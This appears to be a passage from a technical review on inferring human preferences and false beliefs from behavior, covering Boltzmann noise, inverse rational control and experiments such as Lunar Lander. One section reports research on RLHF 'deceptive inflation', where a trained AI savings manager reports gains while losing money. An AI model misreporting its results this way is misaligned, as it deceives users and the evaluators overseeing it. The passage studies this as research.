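where the model error measures how far the assumed behavior is from the person's actual behavior, on average over the situations they encounter. The constant c depends on how strongly choices respond to the reward. A better model of people therefore lowers the limit on the error.

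The first commuter's behavior is consistent with this result. On rainy days he does the opposite of what the learner expects, so the model error is already large.

For false beliefs, Hong and colleagues found that

model error ≤ 2 × number of actions × largest reward × belief error / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor, which is close to one when people care about the distant future. This limit can be too high to be useful. Suppose there are two actions, the largest reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and the person's probabilities for two outcomes are each off by one percentage point. The belief error is the sum of the two differences, 0.02, so the model error can be at most 8. For comparison, if a learner is 99% sure of an action that the person actually chooses by tossing a coin, the model error is only 1.6. With γ at 0.99, the limit rises to 800.

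Skalse and Abate also object to how Hong and colleagues measure errors in the reward. Under this measure, doubling every reward can count as a large error even though it changes no preferences, and reversing a set of tiny rewards counts as a small error. They add that the proof assumes only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that nobody knows how often strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails.

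Experiments are therefore a better guide to ordinary mistakes. Hong and colleagues simulated people crossing a grid toward a goal. Some underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction, and others cared too little about later rewards. In each of three grids, a small mismatch between the simulated person and the learner's model of that person led to a small error in the inferred reward.

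They also collected data from ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from how people flew. Players didn't allow properly for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. A learner that assumed nearly optimal flying would tend to wrongly infer that they preferred to land closer to the middle. The learner's estimate steadily improved as the researchers made its model more like the recorded players.

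This is encouraging, but the test was easy in two respects. The learner had to infer only one number, and the researchers improved its model by mixing in a growing share of behavior copied from the players. Someone modeling an unfamiliar person can't improve the model so directly.

### Mistakes that reveal what people want

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known rewards because nobody knows real people's true rewards for certain. (The landing game avoids this problem by assigning players a goal.) The simulated people had eight kinds of irrationality, such as optimism, shortsightedness and an exaggerated sense of control over chance events. A learner that treated these systematic errors as Boltzmann noise sometimes did worse than one that ignored the behavior and relied on its initial guess.

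The learner often did much better when its model included the kind of error a person made, even if the model got the size of the error wrong. It also did better when it modeled the wrong kind of shortsightedness than when it treated errors as random noise. These results come mostly from small artificial worlds with exact calculations, so they show the potential benefit of a better model more than what a practical algorithm would achieve.

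Chan and colleagues also found that people's irrationality can help a learner that models it correctly. In one simulation, a driver merged into traffic, and the learner had to infer which of four sets of preferences the driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way whatever their preferences. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The learner typically gave the true preferences a probability of 25% when the driver was farsighted, which is no better than chance, and 50% when the driver was shortsighted.

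The first commuter's mistake could be informative in the same way. He takes the motorway when he thinks it saves 6 minutes and avoids it when he thinks it adds 4. A learner that modeled his beliefs could infer that the scenery is worth less than 6 minutes to him, and that he wouldn't drive more than 4 extra minutes to avoid it. If he knew the true times and always took the motorway, his choices would show only that the scenery is worth less than 6 minutes.

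Random errors can also help a learner infer how strong a preference is. If a commuter makes no errors and always takes the motorway, the learner can tell that he prefers it but not by how much. A second commuter takes it on 80% of trips, and that share gives the learner information about the strength of his preference, provided that his errors follow the Boltzmann rule.

In the small simulated worlds, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, at some level of severity, made behavior more informative than rational behavior. The researchers chose the best level for each kind after seeing the results, and many other levels made inference harder. So a particular person's mistakes may help or hurt inference, even when the learner understands them perfectly.

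### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People who rate AI systems can have false beliefs because they don't see everything the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare examples of a system's behavior and developers train the system to produce what people prefer. It cites an early example in which evaluators misinterpreted the movement of a simulated robot hand.

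Its own example is a system that manages someone's savings and tells them their value is rising when it isn't. To add numbers, suppose one run of the system earns 2% and reports it accurately, while another loses 3% and reports a 5% gain. An evaluator who sees only the reports will prefer the second run. A thousand evaluators with the same information will make the same mistake, so training on their judgments will increase a reward model's confidence that the second run is better.

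The noise term can't account for this mistake because the mistake depends on a feature of the behavior, how good the report looks. The commuter's false belief about rain has the same structure, but unlike the motorway, a trained system changes in response to what the learner infers. If inflated reports earn higher scores, training will produce more of them.

The paper calls the resulting behavior deceptive inflation and proves that incomplete observation can lead to such failures. It also cites detailed experimental evidence of deceptive behavior after training with evaluators who had partial information or limited time. Adding evaluators would reduce random disagreement, but it wouldn't correct the mistake unless some of them could check the accounts.

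### Asking the same moral question again

Some variability in people's stated preferences comes from sources other than a stable false belief. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their characteristics in a different order each time.

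In the larger of two studies, one difficult choice was between two patients. The first would gain 25 years of life, had more elderly relatives to look after, and had a healthier weight. The second would gain 20 years but had waited longer and could work more afterward. About 63% of all answers favored the first patient, but many participants didn't always give the same answer when they saw the pair again. On the three difficult pairs, participants gave their less common answer on 12% to 14% of showings, compared with 1% or less on three easy pairs.

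Someone with a fixed belief about these patients, true or false, should give the same answer each time a pair appears. Only five of the 52 people analyzed were perfectly consistent on all six pairs, though this is a demanding standard because each pair appeared up to 20 times. But the measure also makes people look somewhat more stable than they are, because it counts whichever answer the person gave more often. Someone who tossed a coin on all 20 showings would still score about 59%.

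People were also less consistent when the choice was close for them, as the Boltzmann rule predicts. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each characteristic and used these weights to score the patients. On the difficult pairs, consistency rose with the difference between the two scores (rank correlation 0.54). The weights were estimated partly from the same repeated answers, so this test is not fully independent. However, people also took longer when they departed from their usual answer (for one pair, an average of 13.7 seconds rather than 9.1), which fits the idea that they found these choices hard.

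These results suggest that random variation plays some role, but as in the other experiments with repeats, some of the inconsistency could come from changes in people's moods, opinions or ways of deciding. The order of the characteristics also changed, so a fixed habit of giving more weight to the one at the top would look like inconsistency.

### Mistaking noise for structure

A learner can also make the opposite error and explain random choices with a belief or preference that doesn't exist. Boerstler and colleagues came across a version of this problem when they fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the larger study, using the more flexible of two types of model, two models of the same person disagreed on about 20% of pairs. One could mistake this disagreement for a change in how people decide.

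To check this, the researchers simulated participants who always followed the same rule, favoring the patient who had waited longer, then the one with more elderly dependents, and so on. Models fitted to different sessions of these simulated participants still disagreed on about 11% of pairs. More than half of the apparent change in real people could therefore come from fitting a model to only 60 choices.

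Boerstler and colleagues suggest that the remaining difference may reflect real changes in how people decide. But their simulated participants made no random errors. A person with fixed priorities who sometimes wavers on close decisions would also produce more disagreement between models than the simulated participants did. A fairer comparison would simulate people with fixed priorities and realistic errors.

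A learner could easily attribute to the second commuter a belief he doesn't hold. He takes the motorway at random on 80% of days, so on ten rainy days he should take it about eight times. There is a 3% chance that he takes it five times or fewer, which might look like evidence that he thinks rain slows the motorway down. If the learner checks 20 unrelated features, each present on a different ten days, it has about an even chance of finding at least one such pattern. It might then infer that he has a false belief about Mondays or cold mornings, and start correcting it.

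New data would usually reveal this error. But if the pattern recurs on the next ten Mondays, the learner still has to determine whether the driver is wrong about Monday traffic or prefers the other road that day.

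## Estimating a person's wrong model together with their preferences

A preference learner can estimate both the driver's beliefs about Monday traffic and his preferences from what he does. Inverse rational control assumes that people and animals choose the best actions given what they believe and want, and it searches for the beliefs and rewards that would make their behavior rational in this sense. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, call such behavior rational but not optimal. They contrast inverse rational control with inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates only the rewards, and inverse optimal control, which estimates only the model of the world.

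### A forager with two boxes

Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, tried the method on a foraging task. An animal moves between two boxes in which food appears and disappears at random, and the color of each box gives an unreliable hint about whether it contains food. The animal gains one point for food, loses 0.3 points for pressing the button that opens a box, and loses 0.4 for switching boxes.

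The forager in their test was a simulated agent with wrong beliefs. In each time step, food had a 15% chance of appearing in the first box and a 5% chance of disappearing from it, but the agent assumed 20% and 10%. It made similar errors about the second box and overestimated how informative the colors were.

The method has four steps:

1. Define a family of possible agents. Each has a list of parameters, θ, with its assumed rates, its trust in the colors, and its costs and rewards.
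2. Calculate the best policy for each θ. The policy depends on the agent's belief about the food, because the agent can't see into the boxes.
3. Work out what an agent with each θ would have believed at each moment, given what it had seen and done.
4. Choose the θ that makes the observed actions most likely.

The third step is easiest to follow just after the agent has emptied the first box, when it knows that no food is left. If p is its belief that the box contains food, and it ignores the colors, the belief changes by the rule

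next p = p × (1 − disappearance rate) + (1 − p) × appearance rate

Over two steps, p rises from 0 to 20% and then to 34% with the agent's assumed rates, but only to 15% and then to 27% with the true rates. If the agent stands next to the box and thinks only one press ahead, pressing is worthwhile once p exceeds 30%. The agent should therefore press after two steps, while an agent with correct beliefs would wait for a third. The experimenter can't observe p but can calculate it for any θ.

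### The likelihood and the noise that remains in it

If the experimenter sees everything that the agent sees, and beliefs follow a fixed rule, the likelihood of a series of actions is a product:

L(θ) = P(a₁ | b₁, θ) × P(a₂ | b₂, θ) × …

Here aₜ is the action at time t and bₜ is the belief that θ implies at that time. If the agent always took the best action, a single action that didn't fit would make the whole product zero. Wu and colleagues therefore use the Boltzmann choice rule:

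P(a | b, θ) ∝ exp(Q(b, a; θ) / τ)

Q is the total future reward the agent expects after taking action a, with later rewards discounted, and τ is the inverse of β, so a larger τ means more selection noise.

Their agent had a τ of 0.2. In the simplified example, given the agent's beliefs, pressing after two steps is worth 0.04 points more than waiting, so it would press 55% of the time. With correct beliefs, it would press 46% of the time. A single decision is weak evidence of which beliefs the agent holds, but 300 such decisions would typically be about 100 times as likely under its actual beliefs as under the correct ones. Wu and colleagues used 5,000 time steps.

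They also included some inference noise by letting beliefs drift randomly between neighboring values. The experimenter then has to average over the beliefs the agent might have had. Their algorithm alternates between estimating these beliefs with the current θ and improving θ with the current estimate of the beliefs. Each round raises the likelihood, but the search can end at a local peak rather than the best θ.

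Kwon and colleagues add sensory noise, which the experimenter can't observe. Their likelihood averages the product over the observations that the agent might have made:

L(θ) = average over possible observations of [P(a₁ | b₁, θ) × P(a₂ | b₂, θ) × …]

In practice, they use 50 sampled sequences of observations. Their general equations allow for randomness in how the agent updates its beliefs, but the version they tested has none. If a real animal had inference noise, the fitted model would have to account for it through something else.

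### Recovering the beliefs of simulated agents

In the foraging test, the estimated parameters were close to the agent's own. Wu and colleagues then simulated a second agent with the estimated parameters. It chose each action about as often as the original, divided its time between the locations in the same way, and waited about as long between presses.

*Rational thoughts in neural codes* (Wu, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to neural activity, again using data from simulated agents on a foraging task. The method recovered the agents' internal model and rewards. It also recovered how their simulated neural activity represented and updated the task variables.

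The agent in Kwon and colleagues' test had to catch "fireflies", a task that neuroscientists also give to animals and people in virtual reality. A target appears briefly somewhere on the ground, and the agent has to steer to the remembered place and stop close to it. The ground has no landmarks, so the agent must work out its position from the apparent motion of the surface.

Calculating the best policy separately for every θ would take too long in such a task. Kwon and colleagues instead trained a single neural network that receives θ as an input and learns good behavior for all values of θ. The data came from 500 fireflies, with 5 to 15 time points each. This is a realistic amount, because participants in such experiments complete hundreds of trials. The estimates closely matched the agent's true parameters. With less data, the likelihood surface was rougher and its peak was further from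 the true parameters.

These tests check whether the algorithm works when its assumptions are true. The foraging and firefly agents followed the assumed decision process and belonged to the families the researchers searched. If an animal used a shortcut that no θ describes, the method would still return a best-fitting θ. Simulating agents from outside those families would show how misleading that estimate can be.

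### Helping people who misjudge the physics

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, estimated false beliefs from the behavior of real people. Twelve participants played the game *Lunar Lander*. The researchers told their program which of nine landing sites the player was aiming for and had it infer what the player believed about the physics. Hong and colleagues later used the same game but tried to infer the position of the landing pad instead.

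The program tested 100 random settings of seven physical parameters, such as engine power and game speed. For each setting, it calculated how good every action would be with those physics, and then how likely the player's actions were under the Boltzmann rule. Game speed mattered far more than the other parameters. The players' actions best fit a slower game than the real one, with weaker forces. Like the players in Hong and colleagues' study, these players seemed to underestimate gravity.

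The researchers used this estimate to assist the players. When a player pressed a button, the program predicted where the player expected the spacecraft to go under the slower physics. It then fired whichever thruster would come closest to producing that movement under the real physics. The method didn't require information about where the player wanted to land.

Each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied between participants. With assistance, they landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. They also switched actions more often, 84 times per minute instead of 18, and the spacecraft flew 30% more slowly.

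The improvement shows that the estimate was useful, but it is only indirect evidence of what the players believed. A player who understood the physics perfectly but reacted slowly would also play as if the game were slower, and a slower spacecraft is easier for anyone to land. Reddy and colleagues also mention that people may know the real physics but plan with a simplified version because the real one is too demanding. Comparing their program with one that simply slowed the spacecraft by 30% would show how much the inferred belief contributed.

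The study also reveals little about differences between people. The program used a model learned from earlier participants to assist each new one. When the researchers refitted the model to that participant's own unassisted play, they got the same result. The players apparently had the same problem with the game, and the experiment didn't test whether the method could detect a belief that only one of them held.

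### Steering to a remembered place

People who steer toward a remembered target without landmarks must track their position from their own motion, a process called path integration. This task is a good biological case for estimating false beliefs because the experimenter assigns the goal.

Lakshminarasimhan, Petsalis and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic Bayesian Observer Model Reveals Origins of Bias*, had people navigate a virtual environment using only the visual motion of the ground. The paper explains people's stopping points with a prior belief that favors slow speeds. As a simplified example, if this prior makes someone perceive every speed as 80% of its true value, she will travel 5 meters when trying to reach a target 4 meters away.

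A leaky memory could produce a similar error. Suppose she perceives her speed correctly, but every second she forgets 10% of the distance she remembers covering. At 1 meter per second, she would stop after 5.1 meters, which is hard to tell from the effect of the prior. At 2 meters per second, she would have less time to forget and would stop after about 4.5 meters, but if she instead misperceived her speed by a constant proportion, she would still stop after 5. Varying the speed therefore helps to distinguish a wrong belief from a poor memory.

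*Influence of sensory modality and control dynamics on human path integration* (Stavropoulos, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2022) studied a different belief, about how a joystick controls movement. The joystick mainly set the speed on some trials, as in ordinary driving, and the acceleration on others, as on an icy road. A time constant determined where each trial fell between these extremes, and it drifted from trial to trial. Participants saw the ground moving, felt the motion of the platform they sat on, or both. They got no feedback about their performance.

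On average, people stopped short of the target. They covered 88% of the distance when they could only see their motion, 76% when they could only feel it, and 85% with both. A prior for slow speeds would by itself make them go too far, so it can't fully explain these results.

People also traveled further when the time constant was larger. The correlation between the time constant and the error in distance was 0.52 when they could only feel their motion and about 0.36 in the other conditions. Stavropoulos and colleagues had adjusted the maximum speed so that reaching a typical target took about the same time whatever the time constant. The effect is therefore unlikely to have come from tracking motion for longer. They also compared people's stopping points with those expected from someone who didn't adapt to the joystick at all, and concluded that people adapted incompletely. A biased estimate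 of the time constant explained the pattern well.

When a driver releases the joystick, her speed decays gradually, and she coasts a distance equal to her speed multiplied by the time constant. At 1 meter per second with a time constant of 3 seconds, she coasts 3 meters. If she believes the time constant is 2 seconds, she expects to coast only 2 meters, so she releases the joystick too late and overshoots by 1 meter. If the time constant is actually 0.6 seconds and she believes it is 1 second, she stops 0.4 meters short. A driver whose estimates of the time constant stay too close to the average would make both errors.

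A preference learner that assumed these people had correct beliefs would infer that they like to stop past the target on some trials and short of it on others. The experimenters could reject this inference because they had told people where to go.

### How beliefs and preferences can trade places

Without a known goal, behavior can fit very different combinations of what someone wants and how well he pursues it. Suppose that a man always takes the slow road:

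- He may want to arrive late and choose well.
- He may want to arrive early and choose as badly as possible.

Both explanations predict every choice he makes. Reddy and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis of this problem, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2017). Behavior alone doesn't determine both a person's rationality and their rewards, so a learner needs a further assumption or another kind of data.

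The assumption that people are rational given their beliefs rules out the second explanation, because no ordinary false belief makes someone reliably choose the worst road. But it still allows less absurd alternatives. The forager who presses after two steps may believe that the chance of food is 34% and lose 0.3 points per press, or may correctly believe that the chance is 27% and lose 0.23. In both cases, the forager expects to gain 0.04 points by pressing. The Boltzmann rule therefore gives both the same 55% chance of pressing, and observing this one decision, however many times, could not distinguish them.

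The reason is that the expected reward of an action depends on products of probabilities and rewards:

expected reward of a = Σ p(s) × R(s, a)

where s stands for the possible states of the world. Replacing the belief p(s) with another belief q(s), and the reward R(s, a) with R(s, a) × p(s)/q(s), leaves every product unchanged, as long as q(s) isn't zero. A person who thinks an outcome half as likely but cares about it twice as much will therefore act in the same way.

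Schwartenbeck and colleagues use a more general result, the complete class theorems, to argue that many psychiatric conditions could involve correct inference from unusual beliefs. According to these theorems, any behavior that a loss function can describe is also optimal under some prior beliefs. *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* uses the same redundancy to rewrite rewards as prior beliefs about the states in which an agent will end up.

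If a researcher can find a false belief to explain almost any behavior, a good fit is weak evidence that the person holds that belief. The researcher also has to show that the same belief predicts behavior in a situation that wasn't used for the fit.

### Data that separate beliefs from rewards

Changing the rewards can distinguish the two foragers. If the food is worth only half a point, the one with the wrong beliefs needs a 60% chance of food to justify a press and waits seven steps. The one with correct beliefs and the lower cost needs only 46% and presses after five. This works because the experimenter knows that the change affects the value of the food but not how often it appears.

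Reddy and colleagues first estimate a person's beliefs in tasks with known rewards, then use these beliefs to infer unknown rewards in new tasks. They tested this with a simulated user who moved around a grid of 49 squares but had confused the buttons, so that pressing "left" might move him down. A standard learner that assumed he knew the buttons inferred the wrong rewards. When the learner first estimated his confusion from tasks with known targets, it inferred the rewards accurately. An algorithm that estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

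The learner needs to observe the user on more than one known task. If the user is always heading for the same square, the learner can explain everything he does by assuming he expects every button to take him there. Watching him head for different squares rules this out, and the estimates of his beliefs improved as the number of tasks grew. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that the user's beliefs resembled reality, in that he expected each button to do something that some button really does. This helped when he confused the buttons in the same way on every square, but gave mixed results when his confusion differed between squares.

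The two-stage method requires that beliefs carry over from one task to the next. Reddy and colleagues assume that a user's beliefs stay fixed, which is reasonable for someone who has practiced with a machine but still finds it unintuitive. It would be a poor assumption for the rats that adjusted their rule after every trial.

In the joystick experiment, the researchers changed the joystick's dynamics and kept the goal the same. Someone who prefers to stop a meter short should do so however the joystick works, whereas someone with a mistaken belief about the joystick should make different errors at different time constants. A constant preference therefore can't explain errors that vary with the time constant, although difficulty controlling a sluggish joystick might.

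Showing people where they had stopped would be another test, like telling the commuters the true travel times. Smaller errors would count against a preference for stopping short, but they wouldn't prove that a false belief had changed. A participant might learn to push the joystick for a little longer and still misunderstand how it works. Switching to a new time constant would show whether she had learned the dynamics or only a correction for one setting.

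Asking people what they believe takes less effort, and it should work for a commuter who thinks that rain slows the motorway. It works less well for beliefs that people can't put into words. When people played *Lunar Lander* without assistance, they rated the statement that they intuitively understood the physics 4.58 out of 7 on average, slightly above neutral. Yet almost all of them strongly disagreed that they had avoided crashing.

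Schwartenbeck and colleagues describe an experiment that estimated people's beliefs and preferences from their choices about money. Participants received a small offer of 9 to 35 pence and could accept it or wait for a possible 80 pence, at the risk of losing everything. As they waited, the chance of a better offer fell and the chance of losing the first one rose. The researchers estimated each person's beliefs about these chances, sensitivity to differences in money, and confidence that waiting would pay off.

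People with higher estimated confidence accepted the first offer less often and waited longer. The method partly guarantees this, because the confidence estimates came from the same choices. Better evidence came from brain scans, in which activity in dopamine-related midbrain regions followed the model's trial-by-trial changes in confidence. Even so, someone may wait because she is confident or because 80 pence matters a lot to her. Varying the first offer and the length of the wait helps separate these explanations, but the result still depends on the model's assumptions about how confidence and money affect choices.

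The same reasoning applies to the evaluators who preferred a loss-making investment run because of its inflated report. If a learner accounts for their belief in the reports, it can infer that they want their savings to grow, and should then rank the profitable run higher. But if some evaluators distrusted the reports and chose the loss-making run for another reason, such as its clearer layout, the learner would draw the wrong conclusion from their choices. It would need independent evidence of their beliefs, such as their estimates of the true balance.

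### When the noise is in the wrong place

The estimated beliefs also depend on how much noise the model allows. Suppose that a forager knows the true rates of the first box and has just emptied it. After one step, the chance of food is 15%, so a press would lose 0.15 points on average, but she presses on 10% of such occasions anyway. If the researcher assumes the Boltzmann rule and knows that a press costs 0.3, the belief that explains this 10% is

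belief = 0.3 − 2.2τ

With τ at 0.068, the formula gives the correct 15%. If the researcher assumes too little noise and sets τ to 0.05, it gives 19%, and the forager seems too optimistic. With τ at 0.1, it gives 8%, and she seems too pessimistic.

Estimating τ from her other choices would help, but only if the noise is in how she selects actions, as the model assumes. Suppose the noise is in her inference instead. She always takes the action she thinks is best, but presses too early because her estimate of the chance of food fluctuates around 15%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. If the researcher now makes the food four times as valuable, she will press whenever her estimate is above 7.5%, which happens 74% of the time. A model with only selection noise, fitted to her original 10% press rate, predicts that she will press 99% of the time.

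To explain the difference, a researcher using this model would have to conclude either that she values four portions of food as if they were two and a half, or that she now thinks the chance of food is 9%. Both conclusions would be wrong, because her preferences and her average belief are the same as before. The difference arises because the larger reward makes fluctuations in her belief matter more.

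This mistake is realistic, because much of people's variability in the card experiments arose at the inference stage. The double-pass method offers some protection, because a fixed false belief can explain only the deviations that recur when the same stimulus is shown again. If a researcher's model uses fixed beliefs to explain much more than that, it is fitting noise, unless it also captures something that changed between the two showings.

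### Choosing the family of models

Every such estimate starts from a family of models that the researcher has chosen. Some newer methods try to automate this choice. *AutoToM* (2025) builds on Bayesian inverse planning, which infers the beliefs and goals that could have produced someone's actions. If a person can see everything relevant, her goal may be enough to explain her behavior, but if part of the scene is hidden, the model also needs to include her observations and beliefs. *AutoToM* proposes a suitable model for each case, adjusts it step by step, and then runs the inference.

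In *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models*, Nicoletti and Celani reconstruct a decision process from behavior without prior knowledge of the organism's internal mechanisms or environment. This avoids fitting an animal's behavior to the wrong family of models. But a rule that connects signals to actions doesn't by itself separate beliefs from preferences, because both foragers follow the same rule until someone changes the value of the food.

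A larger family of models can also include beliefs with the wrong structure. Wu and colleagues give the example of an animal that thinks the rates of food keep changing when they are fixed, or that has a superstition that food in one box makes food in the other more likely. In principle, their method can test for such beliefs. But each added belief is another way to explain the same actions, so the experiment must include situations in which that belief would change the animal's behavior. To test the superstition, for example, the experimenter could show the animal that one box is full and see whether it becomes quicker to open the other.
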